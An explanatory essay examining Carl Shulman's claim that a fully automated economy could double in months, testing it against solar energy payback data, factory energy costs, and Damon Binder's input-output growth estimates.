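# Carl Shulman's energy payback argument for how fast an AI-run economy could double

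## What did Shulman argue, and what does the argument assume?

Carl Shulman is an independent researcher who has studied the potential economic effects of advanced AI for about twenty years. He argues that once AI and robots can do all the work, the economy can grow as fast as its machines can build copies of themselves. An economy's or industry's doubling time is how long it takes to become twice as large. At a steady continuous growth rate g, the doubling time is 0.693/g, so an economy growing 5% a year doubles roughly every 14 years. Shulman thinks an automated economy could double in months, and eventually perhaps in one month.

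He has made the case mostly in conversation. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, drew out a first version in June 2023, when Shulman was advising Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. A year later Rob Wiblin took him through a fuller version, with objections, in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do whatever people can do with their minds.)

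Both versions start from the idea that a shortage of people limits growth today. A country can add physical capital (the machines, buildings and infrastructure that produce other things) much faster than it can add workers. World population grows by about 1% a year, and if the stock of machines grows much faster than that, each new machine has fewer people to run it and is worth less. Full automation, the assumption that AI and robots can do every task in production, removes this limit because factories can then build the workers too. Doubling the number of chips, robots, factories and power plants should roughly double output, and the larger stock can then build the next doubling.

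In 2001, the economist Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* modelled how machines at first complement human workers and raise their wages, then take over so many jobs that wages can fall. Shulman tries to use the costs of particular machines to work out how fast the economy could grow after this shift.

### Chips, robots and car factories

In the 2023 interview, Shulman expects software to improve first, because a better program can run immediately on every existing chip, while chips with a better design have to be manufactured first. By the time the software gains run out, there is plenty of mental labor but a shortage of physical labor. The world makes only hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year, and the better ones cost about $50,000 each. The car industry makes more than 60 million vehicles a year and takes in over $2 trillion. Shulman would convert its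 plants to making robots, as American industry converted civilian plants to arms production in the Second World War. If the converted plants produced the same mass of machinery as they do now, they could make about a billion human-sized robots a year.

Sixty million cars at a tonne and a half each have the same total mass as a billion robots at 90 kilograms each. But comparing by mass tends to overstate how many robots the car industry could make. Shulman grants that a kilogram of car is worth somewhat less than a kilogram of high-end robot, and robot hands, which he thinks are the scarcest part, are now made only in very small numbers. Until there are enough robots, people would do the manual work, with an AI coaching them through a phone and headset. An industry ten times the size of today's car industry could then make 10 billion robots a year, and human manual labor would no longer matter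 either.

To estimate how long such a set of computers, robots and factories would need to produce another like itself, Shulman begins with financial payback time, the time a machine must work to earn its purchase price. An AI chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars and does the work of a professional earning $100 an hour would pay for itself in a few weeks. At the $30,000 price he quoted in 2024 for Nvidia's H100 chip, this would take 300 hours, or twelve and a half days of continuous running. For robots, he imagines a first-rate factory worker who works around the clock and so produces a few hundred thousand dollars of value a year. A $50,000 robot that replaced this worker would earn its price in a few months.

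The chip calculation treats one chip as one worker, which is true only on average. Shulman estimates that an H100 performs about as many operations per second as a human brain, but it has much less memory, so a brain-sized model would have to run across roughly 1,000 chips and work on thousands of tasks at once. The calculation also assumes software as efficient as the brain.

The assumed wage is a bigger problem, because skilled labour earns $100 an hour when it is scarce, and the scenario makes it abundant. Shulman himself told 80,000 Hours that if energy grows a hundredfold or a thousandfold while cognitive labour grows a millionfold, the price of a lawyer's time relative to a piece of toast must fall by orders of magnitude. A chip would then no longer earn $100 an hour. A payback time of weeks is therefore a good reason to expect a rush of investment at the start, but it is a poor guide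 to how fast the economy grows once that rush is under way.

When Patel remarked that the discussion so far concerned the financial return, Shulman answered that financial and physical returns would diverge and that the physical return mattered. He therefore excludes wages from the cost of a robot, leaving raw materials, the factory, and the time of the robots that build it. He guesses that larger scale, better design and cheap expert supervision might cut the cost tenfold, to about $5,000 at today's pace of production.

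Faster growth pushes the cost of each robot back up. Firms today spread a factory's cost over everything it makes in its lifetime, perhaps ten years for the plant and five for some of the equipment. To double within a year, an industry has to build a whole new factory for that year's output and charge the full cost to that output, which raises the capital cost per robot about tenfold. The factory keeps working afterwards, but its later output matters less in an industry that doubles every year.

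The two factors of ten roughly cancel, so a robot still costs about $50,000, as it does today, and does work worth several hundred thousand dollars a year. Shulman concludes from this that the robot population could double in less than a year, and later in months. But his calculation is only partly physical, because he removes human wages from the cost of the robot and still uses them to value its work. A fully physical calculation would count the robot-hours, steel and electricity that go into a robot and into its share of the factory, the mine and the power plant. Shulman does not give this count in the 2023 interview.

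In 2024 Shulman applied the same correction to chips, using figures for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the world in chip manufacturing. In 2022 TSMC had about $70 billion in revenue and about $100 billion of plant and equipment on its balance sheet. To recover the full value of that plant and equipment in one year on top of its normal revenue, it would have needed about $170 billion in sales, or 2.4 times as much. This is a much smaller increase than tenfold, and Shulman thinks buyers would gladly pay it while chips are so cheap relative to the labour they replace. But the calculation covers only TSMC's own plant and equipment. The companies that make its lithography machines, and their suppliers, would need new factories too.

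### The solar step

In the 2024 interview, Shulman added energy to the argument, because the energy supply must also double if the economy is to double. Neither part of the 2023 interview includes this step. He used energy payback time, which is how long an energy source must run to produce as much energy as it took to build. Researchers already estimate this for solar panels because it helps show how much carbon the panels save. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that the best cells have an energy payback time of under a year, and that thin-film cells, which take less energy to make, need about two-thirds of a year in an equatorial desert.

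He then makes a correction like the one for robots. Standard studies divide the energy used to build a panel factory among all the panels it will make over five or ten years. An industry that is going to double next year must use that energy now, so its real payback time is longer, though he does not say by how much.

He weighs this against further progress in solar panels. Early commercial panels in the 1950s cost about $1,800 per watt, and panels now cost around $1. He thinks another improvement of a factor of ten or so is plausible. Manufacturers could also make panels that wear out sooner but take less to build. From this he gets an energy doubling time of about one month.

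A doubling time of one month leaves little margin. Two-thirds of a year is eight months, and a tenfold improvement in solar technology would cut that payback time to 24 days. If we treat payback time and doubling time as the same, which is close enough for a rough check, the new factories can lengthen the payback by only about a quarter before it exceeds a month. If they lengthen it by more, solar technology has to improve more than tenfold. Shulman also says that the energy needed to make panels has fallen enormously, but the historical figures he gives are prices, which can fall for other reasons, such as cheaper labour and larger factories. An 1,800-fold fall in dollars per watt therefore does not imply a comparable fall in energy per watt.

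Growth at this speed could not last long. Shulman estimates that humans use on the order of 10¹³ watts and that about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. Capturing 5% of that sunlight would give a thousand times today's supply. That is ten doublings, which would take ten months at one a month or ten years at one a year. He had made the general point in 2023, when Patel asked him about the far future in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. He said that doublings that take four months, then two, then one run out very quickly, and that change then becomes slow.

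### The comparison with living things

In both interviews Shulman uses examples from biology to show that much faster copying is physically possible. Cyanobacteria, which live on sunlight, can double in as little as 12 hours, and duckweed in a couple of days. Fruit flies, each with a small working body and brain, can multiply a hundredfold in a matter of weeks. If that takes three weeks, they double about every three days.

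Shulman added some cautions in 2023. Bacteria that divide every 20 minutes depend on food supplied by something else, and the equipment that supplies it would take longer to copy. A brain grows its own wiring, so nobody can load a trained AI into it as they could onto a chip. He also chose not to rely on artificial molecular machinery, because its chemistry is in dispute and he thought he could reach many of the same conclusions without it.

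Wiblin objected that the comparison relies on the fastest cases. Small, simple organisms double in days, mice perhaps in a couple of months, and human populations grow by at most about 4% a year, doubling every 17 years. An economy that makes computer chips is more complicated than any of them, so perhaps it should take years to double.

Shulman agreed that the trend is real but gave two reasons why it might not carry over. First, wild animals spend much of their energy finding food, whereas a farmed chicken with unlimited feed outgrows a wild adult in six weeks. Second, a person needs years of education, while developers can train an AI once, on thousands of chips in parallel, and then copy it in full.

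The point about learning is strong because it removes what is probably the largest single reason people take so long to replace themselves. The chicken example is less convincing. It shows how fast one body can put on weight, but at six weeks the bird has not yet laid an egg, and other people provide its feed, heated shed and hatchery. A self-copying economy has to build its own supply of energy and materials as it grows, which is what slows animals down in the wild.

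Designs for self-copying machines suggest that Wiblin's trend may not be confined to biology. In 1995 the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed a desert colony of small solar-powered robots, "auxons", that would make more solar panels and robots from dirt and air. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), the colony was to double every three to six months, but Lackner and Wendt never tried to show that it could make every material it needed. Bass explained in *Robot, Build Thyself* that they wanted to show that the idea was not impossible, rather than draw up blueprints.

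Freitas and Merkle also compared how long proposed machines of different weights would take to copy themselves. The auxons, at about 20 kilograms, would take four to five months, a 100-ton lunar factory that NASA studied would take a year, and a 443-ton space probe would take almost 54 years. They place all three near a line on which copying time rises with the fourth root of mass. The fit is loose, since the probe weighs about four times as much as the factory but would take about 54 times as long. The designs exist only on paper, so the copying times depend on what engineers assumed.

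The doubling time depends on the size of the smallest set of machines that can copy itself, not on the total amount of machinery. A pond full of duckweed doubles as fast as a single plant, so long as it has room. For an industrial economy, the smallest set is very large because it has to include mines, smelters, chip plants and all their suppliers. Shulman told Patel that a compact "seed" able to regrow industry would be a very extreme technological demand. Biology therefore shows that physics allows a solar-powered system, including its computers, to double in days, but it doesn't provide an estimate for an industry of steel and silicon.

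### Possible, likely and desirable speeds

Shulman's confidence varies with the claim. He treats doubling in days as possible, because living things do it. He expects doubling in months from robots as engineers understand them now, with large but historically normal falls in cost. He said one month for energy "looks like something we would get to" after a further round of invention, but gave no probability for that figure. When Wiblin asked for a probability, Shulman said it was more likely than not that a transition broadly like the one he had described would at least clearly begin within 20 years. He also thought it "quite likely" that a self-copying industry would at some stage grow rapidly until it reached natural resource limits.

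The shorter doubling times also need more assumptions. Shulman says his basic argument does not require AI more capable than the best humans, since duplicating workers and machines increases output, just as Japan, with more of both, produces more than Singapore. That holds for the claim that growth would speed up a great deal, but the one-month figure requires solar technology to improve about tenfold, and the figure for robots requires a similar fall in costs. Duplicating today's equipment, with today's energy payback and the extra factories to build, would give a doubling time closer to a year or more.

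The argument also assumes that automation is close to complete. If some necessary task still needs people, the number of people limits growth again. Shulman accepts that partial automation can be worth very little. His example is a self-driving car that saves the driver's wage but has ten times as many accidents, which makes the insurance unaffordable.

Shulman does not recommend growing as fast as machines would allow. He told 80,000 Hours that even someone strongly in favour of growth might be content for the economy to double every year instead of every month, and that he had "reasonable hope" the world would not grow at the maximum speed.

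## How does energy payback limit growth, and could solar power double in a month?

Suppose a solar industry uses all the electricity from its panels to make more panels. If the energy payback time is T years, each panel produces enough energy in a year to make 1/T new panels. The industry's growth rate is therefore 1/T per year, and its doubling time is 0.693T years. Doubling takes less time than payback because new panels supply power for making more panels as soon as they are running. With a payback time of one year, the industry could double in 8.3 months. To double in the one month that Shulman suggests, it would need a payback time of 44 days.

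The growth rate 1/T is an upper bound, reached only if all of the panels' output goes into making new panels. If only a quarter does, because the rest lights homes or runs computers, growth falls to a quarter of the limit. In *Photovoltaics Report*, a survey from Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Solar Energy Systems, Philipps and Warmuth (2026) put the payback time at about one year and the growth of the world market at about 27% a year. With those figures, making new panels takes energy equal to roughly a quarter of what existing panels produce, leaving the rest for other uses. If payback took four years, the same growth would absorb nearly all of the output.

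### Adding the factories

The simple limit treats factories as free. To include them, call the fleet's yearly energy output K and its growth rate g. The industry adds gK of new output each year, and each unit of that takes direct energy a, measured in years of the panels' output. It also needs factories able to add gK a year, and it has to enlarge those factories at the rate g as well. So each year it builds new factory capacity of g × gK. If each unit of factory capacity takes energy c to build, the industry's total energy use is agK + cg²K. Setting this equal to K, the most it can spend, gives

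g(a + cg) = 1.

The unit of c is years squared, because a factory's capacity is itself a rate, panels per year.

If, for example, a tenth of Shulman's payback time of two-thirds of a year is factory energy, spread over a factory life of ten years, then a is 0.6 and c is 0.67 (a tenth of two-thirds of a year, multiplied by ten years). The simple bound allows a doubling in 5.5 months, but the full equation gives 9.7 months. At that speed, factories account for almost half of the industry's energy use, up from a tenth, because a fast-growing industry always has far more new factories than old ones.

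Cutting every energy requirement tenfold brings the doubling time down to about 2.4 months, which is still longer than one month. Because the factory term contains g squared, growth rises only with the square root of the improvement when factories take most of the energy, so a tenfold improvement would speed growth up by only about 3.2 times. Even if the panels themselves took no energy to make, the energy needed to build these improved factories would keep the doubling time at about 2.1 months.

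If factories were lighter, lasting one year instead of ten and taking a tenth as much energy to build, the doubling time would fall to just under a month. At these speeds, Shulman's idea of shorter-lived panels matters even more when applied to factories. Running a factory for more hours also helps, since doubling its yearly output halves c.

### Measured payback times

Stucki, Götz and colleagues (2024) calculated payback times on an average European roof for the International Energy Agency's solar programme, IEA PVPS, in *Environmental Life Cycle Assessment of Electricity from PV systems*. They found 1.0 years for monocrystalline silicon, the standard type today, and 0.8 years for cadmium telluride, a thin film. Multicrystalline silicon and another thin film, copper indium selenide, each took 1.2 years, but their data are older because both have almost left the market. Frischknecht (2022)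 gave 1.2 years for monocrystalline silicon and 0.9 for cadmium telluride in *Environmental life cycle assessment of electricity from PV systems*.

Location affects energy payback time more than panel type does. Fraunhofer researchers compared the same Chinese-made silicon panel in different countries and found that its energy payback time was 0.44 years in India and 1.42 years in Canada (pv magazine, *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV*, 2021). Shulman's figure of two-thirds of a year for thin-film panels in a desert is therefore reasonable.

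Some studies find much longer payback times. *Reducing the environmental impact of large-scale photovoltaic systems through technological progress* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) found payback times of 3.15 to 4.69 years for six large plants on the Tibetan Plateau, which is sunnier than most of Europe. Much of the difference comes from how the studies count energy. Primary energy is the energy in fuel before a power station burns it, and a power station turns well under half of it into electricity. Li and colleagues compared the primary energy that went into the plants with the electricity that came out. IEA PVPS instead counts each unit of solar electricity as the fuel energy a conventional power station would have used to produce it.

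In the IEA PVPS data, Stucki and colleagues report that a silicon system uses 0.44 megajoules of fossil energy for each kilowatt-hour it produces over 30 years. The energy payback time is 3.7 years if the system's output counts as plain electricity, but one year under their own convention.

The right comparison for growth is between the electricity used to make solar panels and the electricity they generate, because an economy that runs on solar has no power-station fuel to save. If the factories use only electricity, counting primary energy on both sides gives the same answer, since the conversion factor cancels. In that case, Li and colleagues' method makes payback look too slow. But some factories burn fuel directly for heat, and replacing that heat takes nearly as much electricity as the fuel contained. The payback time relevant to growth is therefore somewhat above one year on a European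 roof, and well below 3.7 years.

Standard payback times also leave out storage and most of the grid. Beck (2026), in *Photovoltaics beyond the panel*, estimated how much the energy return of a Central European system of 80% wind and 20% solar falls when it has to supply power at all times. Without backup, the system returns 10.7 to 16.0 times the energy invested. With hydrogen storage to cover the winter, it returns 3.4 to 7.7 times, so payback takes two to three times as long. With batteries that cover 24 hours, it returns 0.7 to 2.3 times, and below 1 the system never repays its energy.

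Beck presents these figures as benchmarks, not forecasts, and a cloudy region with long winters is a hard case. A desert near the equator mainly needs storage for the night, and some factories could run only by day. Li and colleagues even found that a modest amount of storage shortened one plant's payback time by 0.14 years, because less of its power went to waste. Still, counting only the panels understates the payback time for an economy that needs power around the clock.

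Data on the energy embodied in factories is harder to find. Willis, Rigby and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability outlook for leading silicon photovoltaic technologies from 2023–2034 in Europe*, exclude manufacturing equipment from their comparison of silicon panels. For the newest IEA PVPS inventory, *Life Cycle Inventories of Photovoltaic Systems*, Götz, Deuber and colleagues (2026) collected data on 83 factories and added simulated production lines that include the factories' own infrastructure. But the factory entries are rough. In a sample table that Stucki (2026) presented in *Life Cycle Inventories and Analysis of PV Systems*, the share of a cell factory assigned to each square metre of cells has an uncertainty factor of 3, compared with 1.07 for the electricity used to make the cells. This uncertainty hardly matters in ordinary payback studies, where the factory's share of the result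 is small, but it matters in a fast-growing industry, where that share is about half.

### Do energy costs fall as fast as prices?

Shulman's case for another tenfold improvement rests on falling prices. Philipps and Warmuth report that panel prices fall by about 26.7% each time cumulative production doubles. If cumulative production grows 27% a year, prices fall by around two-thirds in ten years.

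Embodied energy, all the energy used to make a thing from raw material to installation, has fallen much more slowly. Li and colleagues found 20.0 to 26.3 terajoules per megawatt for plants that opened in 2013 and 2016, and 18.9 to 22.9 for those that opened in 2021 and 2023, a drop of only 5 to 13%. The energy in the panels rose because monocrystalline silicon takes more energy to make, but lighter mountings and better electrical equipment brought the total down. Payback improved by about a third, mainly because newer panels turn more sunlight into electricity.

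Six plants in one region are a small sample, and progress is faster in the IEA PVPS data, where the fossil energy needed for each kilowatt-hour from monocrystalline panels fell 13% between the 2021 and 2023 updates. At that pace, a tenfold fall would take about 33 years, although AI researchers might achieve it much sooner.

The carbon figures look better still. Stucki gives 19.7 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour for a European rooftop system, down from 35.8 in the 2023 update. Some of the drop reflects real improvements in manufacturing. pv magazine's *IEA PVPS updates benchmark PV life cycle inventory with 83 factory assessments* (2026) attributes the smaller footprint to thinner wafers, thinner saw wires and more recycled silicon. But carbon also falls when factories buy cleaner power, and the new data come from manufacturers competing in French tenders that reward low emissions.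 The two updates also assume different system sizes and yields.

ITRPV (2026), the solar industry's technology roadmap, attributes the steep price drop of 2024 partly to overcapacity and market conditions, and the slight rise in 2025 to new regulation in China. The price history is therefore weak evidence that a tenfold cut in energy is possible, though Shulman may still be right that it is.

Refining the silicon and making the wafers, cells and panels takes about 275 kilowatt-hours of electricity per kilowatt of capacity, based on the electricity use that Stucki and colleagues list for each step. A European roof system produces that much in three and a half months. Much of the remaining energy in a one-year payback goes into other materials and equipment, such as glass, mountings and inverters, so better silicon processing alone cannot cut the energy needed for the whole system tenfold.

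### A solar system built to copy itself

In 2026 the researcher Damon Binder worked out how fast a solar power system could copy itself if engineers designed it for that purpose. Binder began with today's technology, using the 2017 United States input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry and so also capture the suppliers' suppliers. If robots did all the work and factories ran at emergency rates, a power sector made of today's large solar farms would have a payback time of 1.57 years and could double at most once every 13 months. Solar power was the slowest of the sectors Binder compared. The payback time was about a month for machine tools and less than three weeks for steel.

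The new design saves energy mainly by using less material. Better chemistry would save little, since the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the thermodynamic minimum energy, and decades of engineering have barely narrowed that gap. But today's solar farms are heavy because they have to last about 25 years. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel only has to last longer than it takes to copy itself, so Binder designs everything to last one year.

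The panel is a plastic film that robots unroll on the ground and pin down with steel staples. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, whereas the glass alone in a conventional panel weighs around 8 kilograms. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light well, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. One layer absorbs visible light and the other near-infrared, which makes the panel a tandem cell. At a sunny site, each square metre would deliver 40 watts, averaged over day and night. Making a square metre would take about 4 megajoules, and it would generate that much energy in little more than a day.

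Most of the energy needed to build the system goes into delivering the power. Batteries, converters and 1,000 kilometres of transmission line raise the payback time to 10.4 days, and the electrical equipment accounts for nearly two-thirds of that. At 3,000 kilometres, the payback time is 28 days. Batteries save energy over long distances because a line without them has to carry the midday peak, which takes about 2.5 times as much metal for the same average power.

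Binder then adds the factories, using the same equation from the worked example above. For each of 36 industrial processes, Binder estimates how long a plant must run before the energy passing through it equals the energy used to build it. For example, an aluminium smelting cell embodies 2.6 terajoules and each year produces metal that embodies 62 terajoules, so it breaks even in 16 days. With all 36 processes included, a is 10.4 days and c is 154 days squared, and the doubling time rises from 7 days to 13.

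Construction lag, the time between committing materials to a new plant and the plant's first output, slows growth further. Energy committed early could have gone into growth in the meantime, so energy spent one doubling time before the first output effectively counts twice. Binder estimates that most plants would take two to three weeks to build and the hottest ones up to five weeks. With these delays, the full design's doubling time is about 16 days.

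| Design | Payback (days) | Doubling with factories (days) | Doubling with factories and lags (days) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On site, no storage | 1.7 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| On site, with storage | 4.3 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 km, no storage | 12.3 | 19 | 23 |
| 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 | 13 | 16 |

These times assume that each factory is next to its suppliers. If every link in the supply chain added 12 days of transport and waiting, the doubling times would still be between about ten days and a month.

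Binder also tested how much the result depends on unusually light factories. With factories as heavy as today's, the 1,000-kilometre design with storage would double in 32 days before lags, close to Shulman's one month. If direct energy stays the same, this implies that today's factories take around 160 days to break even. The worked example above implies about 400 days, so its factories are probably too heavy and its estimate of 2.4 months too long. Even so, the drop from a year to a month comes mainly from using much lighter panels, cables and batteries.

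### What the fast design depends on

Nobody has built such a system. Perovskite tandem cells have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory, and Binder assumes 25% for finished panels, but no manufacturer makes them at close to the necessary scale. The film's barrier layers, only thousandths of a millimetre thick, would also have to keep water away from the perovskite for a year outdoors.

The batteries are another open question. They store energy by turning iron ore into metallic iron and release it by letting the iron rust. Because the ore is very easy to obtain, they need about a tenth as much material per unit of stored energy as lithium-ion batteries, but they return only about 55% of the energy put in. The design relies on a carbon-based catalyst that has worked for hundreds of hours in tests, while a year of service is 8,760 hours. If it fails, switching to simpler catalysts would lower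 the efficiency to about 50%, which would slow the system but not stop it.

The factory estimates are less reliable. Binder used the AI model Claude to estimate how light a plant for each process could be and how long it would take to build. Most would be between one and six times lighter than the same sector today, which seems plausible for plants that need to last only a year. The build time of two to three weeks has less support, since it assumes unlimited robot labour and just-in-time deliveries.

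Materials would run short after a few doublings. At 100 terawatts, five to six times the world's present energy use, the design would need 9.1 million tonnes of iodine and 0.31 million tonnes of caesium. Known reserves, the deposits that miners can profitably extract today, hold 6.3 million tonnes of iodine and at most 0.19 million tonnes of caesium. Tin reserves would run out before 1,000 terawatts. Seawater could supply more iodine at a higher cost, and other perovskite recipes might avoid caesium. But these substitutes would have to be ready within about 40 days, because a system that started from today's energy supply and doubled every 16 days would reach 100 terawatts by then.

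## How fast could the whole economy copy itself?

A solar industry that doubles every 16 days needs supplies of steel, cable, robots and chips that double just as fast. If one essential supplier grows more slowly, the solar industry has to slow down to match it, so rapid growth in energy supply alone cannot make the whole economy grow fast.

To estimate how fast all industries could grow together, Binder again used input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. According to Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Leontief used them in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Combined with data on how much equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out, the tables yield the von Neumann growth rate. This is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can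 grow with given production methods if it reinvests all its output.

### An example with two industries

Suppose an economy makes only electricity and machinery. Each dollar of machinery takes 20 cents of electricity to make. A power plant that generates $1 of electricity a year takes $4 of machinery to build, and a factory that makes $1 of machinery a year takes 20 cents of machinery to build. A tenth of all equipment wears out each year.

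To make $100 billion of machinery a year, this economy needs $20 billion of factories and $20 billion of electricity, which takes $80 billion of power plants to generate. Of the new machinery, $10 billion replaces worn-out equipment and $90 billion adds to the existing $100 billion stock of power plants and factories. The von Neumann growth rate is therefore 0.9 a year, and the economy doubles in just over nine months.

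The power plant took 80 cents of electricity to build and generates $1 of electricity a year, so its energy payback time is 0.8 years. By itself, that would allow a growth rate of 1.25 a year. A factory makes machinery worth its own cost in 0.2 years, which would allow a rate of 5 a year. In the whole economy the two times add up to one year, so the growth rate is 1.0 a year before subtracting wear. The economy can't grow faster than the slower industry alone would allow, and the other industry reduces growth further. Even if power plants cost nothing, doubling would still take about seven weeks because of the factories.

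For hundreds of industries, the same calculation takes the form

x = (A + D + gB)x.

Here x is each industry's yearly output, A is what each industry uses up per dollar of output, D is what it needs to replace worn-out equipment, and B is the equipment it has to own. A computer finds the growth rate g and the mix of industries at which every industry supplies exactly what the others need.

### Today's methods without human workers

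In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder did this calculation with the 2017 tables for 398 American industries. Binder added an industry that makes robots and another that runs data centres, and assumed that they replace all human labour and that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017.

Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot body working around the clock replaces about four full-time workers. Replacing any worker, in a factory or an office, also requires an AI running in a data centre. Following a 2020 estimate by Joseph Carlsmith, Binder assumes that 10¹⁵ operations per second are enough to match a human brain. On that assumption, $425,000 spent on a data centre built around a server with eight AI chips replaces about 130 workers.

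At these prices, replacing people takes only a small share of the economy's output. In the fastest-growing mix, robots make up 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%. Most of the growth effort goes into ordinary heavy industry, with construction rising from 4.7% of output to 19.5% and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%.

The result depends on how many hours the factories run. At emergency utilisation, plants run around the clock, as in a wartime mobilisation, with realistic pauses for maintenance. Binder's upper case assumes every plant runs all 168 hours of the week. Each row of the table adds a cost to the row above.

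| Costs included | Growth per year, emergency | Doubling time (months) | Growth per year, all week | Doubling time (months) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equipment only, labour free | 0.85 | 9.8 | 1.38 | 6.0 |
| Robots and computing | 0.79 | 10.5 | 1.26 | 6.6 |
| Harder mining | 0.70 | 11.9 | 1.20 | 6.9 |
| Construction lags | 0.59 | 14 | 0.95 | 9 |

With everything included, the economy doubles in 1.2 years at emergency utilisation and in about 9 months if plants never stop. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the two. The 9-month figure is an upper limit on speed, since tools wear out and equipment has to cool even when robots do the maintenance.

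The results are similar for other rich countries. With free labour and current working hours, growth ranges from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France. This range excludes Britain and Ireland, where Binder found problems in the data.

Binder also tested a case in which robots cost ten times as much and AI needs ten times as much computing. At emergency utilisation, and before accounting for mining and lags, growth falls from 0.79 to 0.46 a year and the doubling time rises from 10.5 months to 18. Growth therefore falls by more than two-fifths, although Binder later wrote that a tenfold cost increase would not affect it significantly. The computing requirement could exceed the tenfold case, because Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing needed to match the brain spans four orders of magnitude.

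### Mining and construction lags

As mines use up their best deposits, they need more equipment for each tonne of metal. Binder estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines will need two to three times as much over the first several doublings, and iron mines about 1.5 times as much. This would lower growth by only about 0.02 a year, because mining is a small part of the economy.

Oil and gas matter much more. If they needed five times as much equipment, growth before lags would fall from 0.79 to 0.58 a year. Building enough factories and infrastructure to quadruple the economy would also use up most of the remaining oil. Replacing fossil fuels with solar power and four hours of batteries, at the costs expected for 2030, would lower growth to 0.45, and replacing them with nuclear power would lower it to 0.50. The table doubles the equipment that mines and wells need to allow for harder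 mining, which lowers growth only to 0.70. That allowance is too small for an economy that gives up fossil fuels, and Binder puts the doubling time of such an economy closer to two years than to one.

Construction lags cost more the faster the economy grows. At 0.8 a year, materials that sit in an unfinished factory for two years could have grown nearly fivefold elsewhere. For a single industry that would grow at rate r without delays, a lag of L years reduces growth to the g that solves

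g = r × e^(−gL).

An industry that could grow at a rate r of 0.79 a year without delays grows at only 0.49 if construction takes a year. Doubling r raises growth only to 0.75, because the same delay reduces growth more when the industry is growing faster. Better machines therefore bring smaller gains unless construction also speeds up.

Binder's main estimate uses an average lag of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Builders add materials gradually, so the average lag is about half the construction time, and six months corresponds to a building that takes a year. Most factories now take one to two years, although Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Even with average lags of two years for buildings and six months for equipment, the economy would grow at 0.46 a year before mining became harder, doubling in 18 months, which is still far faster than today's growth.

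### Redesigning production with known methods

The 2017 methods still include offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments, which an automated economy could run without. In later work, Binder removed these and assumed that robots could build as fast as the quickest projects on record. These changes raised growth at emergency utilisation from 0.68 to 0.88 a year, a doubling time of nine and a half months. This is the most secure of Binder's improvements, because an economy without human workers does not need offices for them.

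Binder then assumed that average factories would be closer to the best ones, that equipment would be cheaper and shorter-lived, and that more robot labour would replace specialised machinery, because robots and computing would supply labour at about 8% of today's wages. Together, these changes raise growth to between 1.28 and 1.41 a year.

The evidence for them is weaker. Binder again relied on Claude, this time to judge how far engineers could cut down each kind of equipment. The estimates of how firms swap machines for workers come from small changes in wages, not from wages falling by more than 90%.

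Older production methods may also let the economy copy itself faster. For 70 years, American industry has replaced workers with machinery, which raises output per worker but also the amount of equipment needed for each unit of output. Binder calculates that if labour had been free, the American economy of 1947 could have copied itself more than twice as fast as the 2017 economy. Binder therefore used a computer to select the best methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 for up to 97 industries with comparable products.

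For goods that Binder could compare in physical units, such as tonnes of aluminium, Binder estimated growth of 1.12 a year from the older methods and the removal of human facilities. The estimate rose to between 1.69 and 1.84 when Binder used all 97 industries and added better management and shorter-lived equipment. Binder's central range is 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months, which supports Shulman's claim that an automated economy could double in months. Doubling in one month would require a growth rate of 8.3 a year, about four times the top of Binder's range.

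### A second estimate of about a year

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) divides the growth of an automated economy into stages and estimates how fast each could go. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to direct human workers at first, much as Shulman imagines an AI coaching people through a headset. They argue that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. A tenfold rise is 3.3 doublings, so if it took three to five years, output would double every 11 to 18 months. Most of that gain would come from making people more productive, which cannot go on indefinitely.

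Robots would then take over the physical work. Davidson and Hadshar argue that with current physical technology and fully automated cognitive work, robots and factories could copy themselves about once a year. They expect nanotechnology, machines that build structures at a very small scale, to come last.

Their yearly doubling agrees with Binder's result for today's methods, and both are slower than the doubling every few months that Shulman expects after costs fall. The agreement is encouraging, though the two estimates are not fully independent because Davidson commented on Binder's drafts. Binder's figure does rest on separate evidence, the government's records of what industries buy and own.

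Economic theory supports the claim that growth would speed up. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can copy themselves, would dramatically raise growth even without automated research. Automating research would make growth rise sooner but might not be enough on its own. Input-output tables help estimate how fast the economy could grow.

### Is energy the main limit?

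Binder also calculated how much the energy source affects the whole economy's maximum growth rate. With today's energy mix, the maximum is 1.15 a year, a doubling time of about 7 months. If the economy runs on electricity from today's large solar farms, the maximum falls to 0.48 a year, a doubling time of 17 months. Both figures assume emergency utilisation and leave out equipment that serves only human workers.

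In the solar case, energy is nearly the main limit on growth. The power sector alone would cap growth at 0.64 a year, and including the other industries lowers that by a quarter. The exact figure is uncertain. Binder's earlier calculation gave 0.61 for an all-solar grid without batteries at 2023 costs, and 0.37 with four hours of storage.

With today's energy mix, no single industry is the bottleneck. Oil and gas extraction has the longest payback time, about 40 days, which by itself would allow a growth rate of 9 per year. The whole economy's rate is only 1.15, about an eighth of that, because each industry also needs buildings, machines and materials from the others. If energy were free, the rate would rise to about 1.5, and the economy would still take five and a half months to double.

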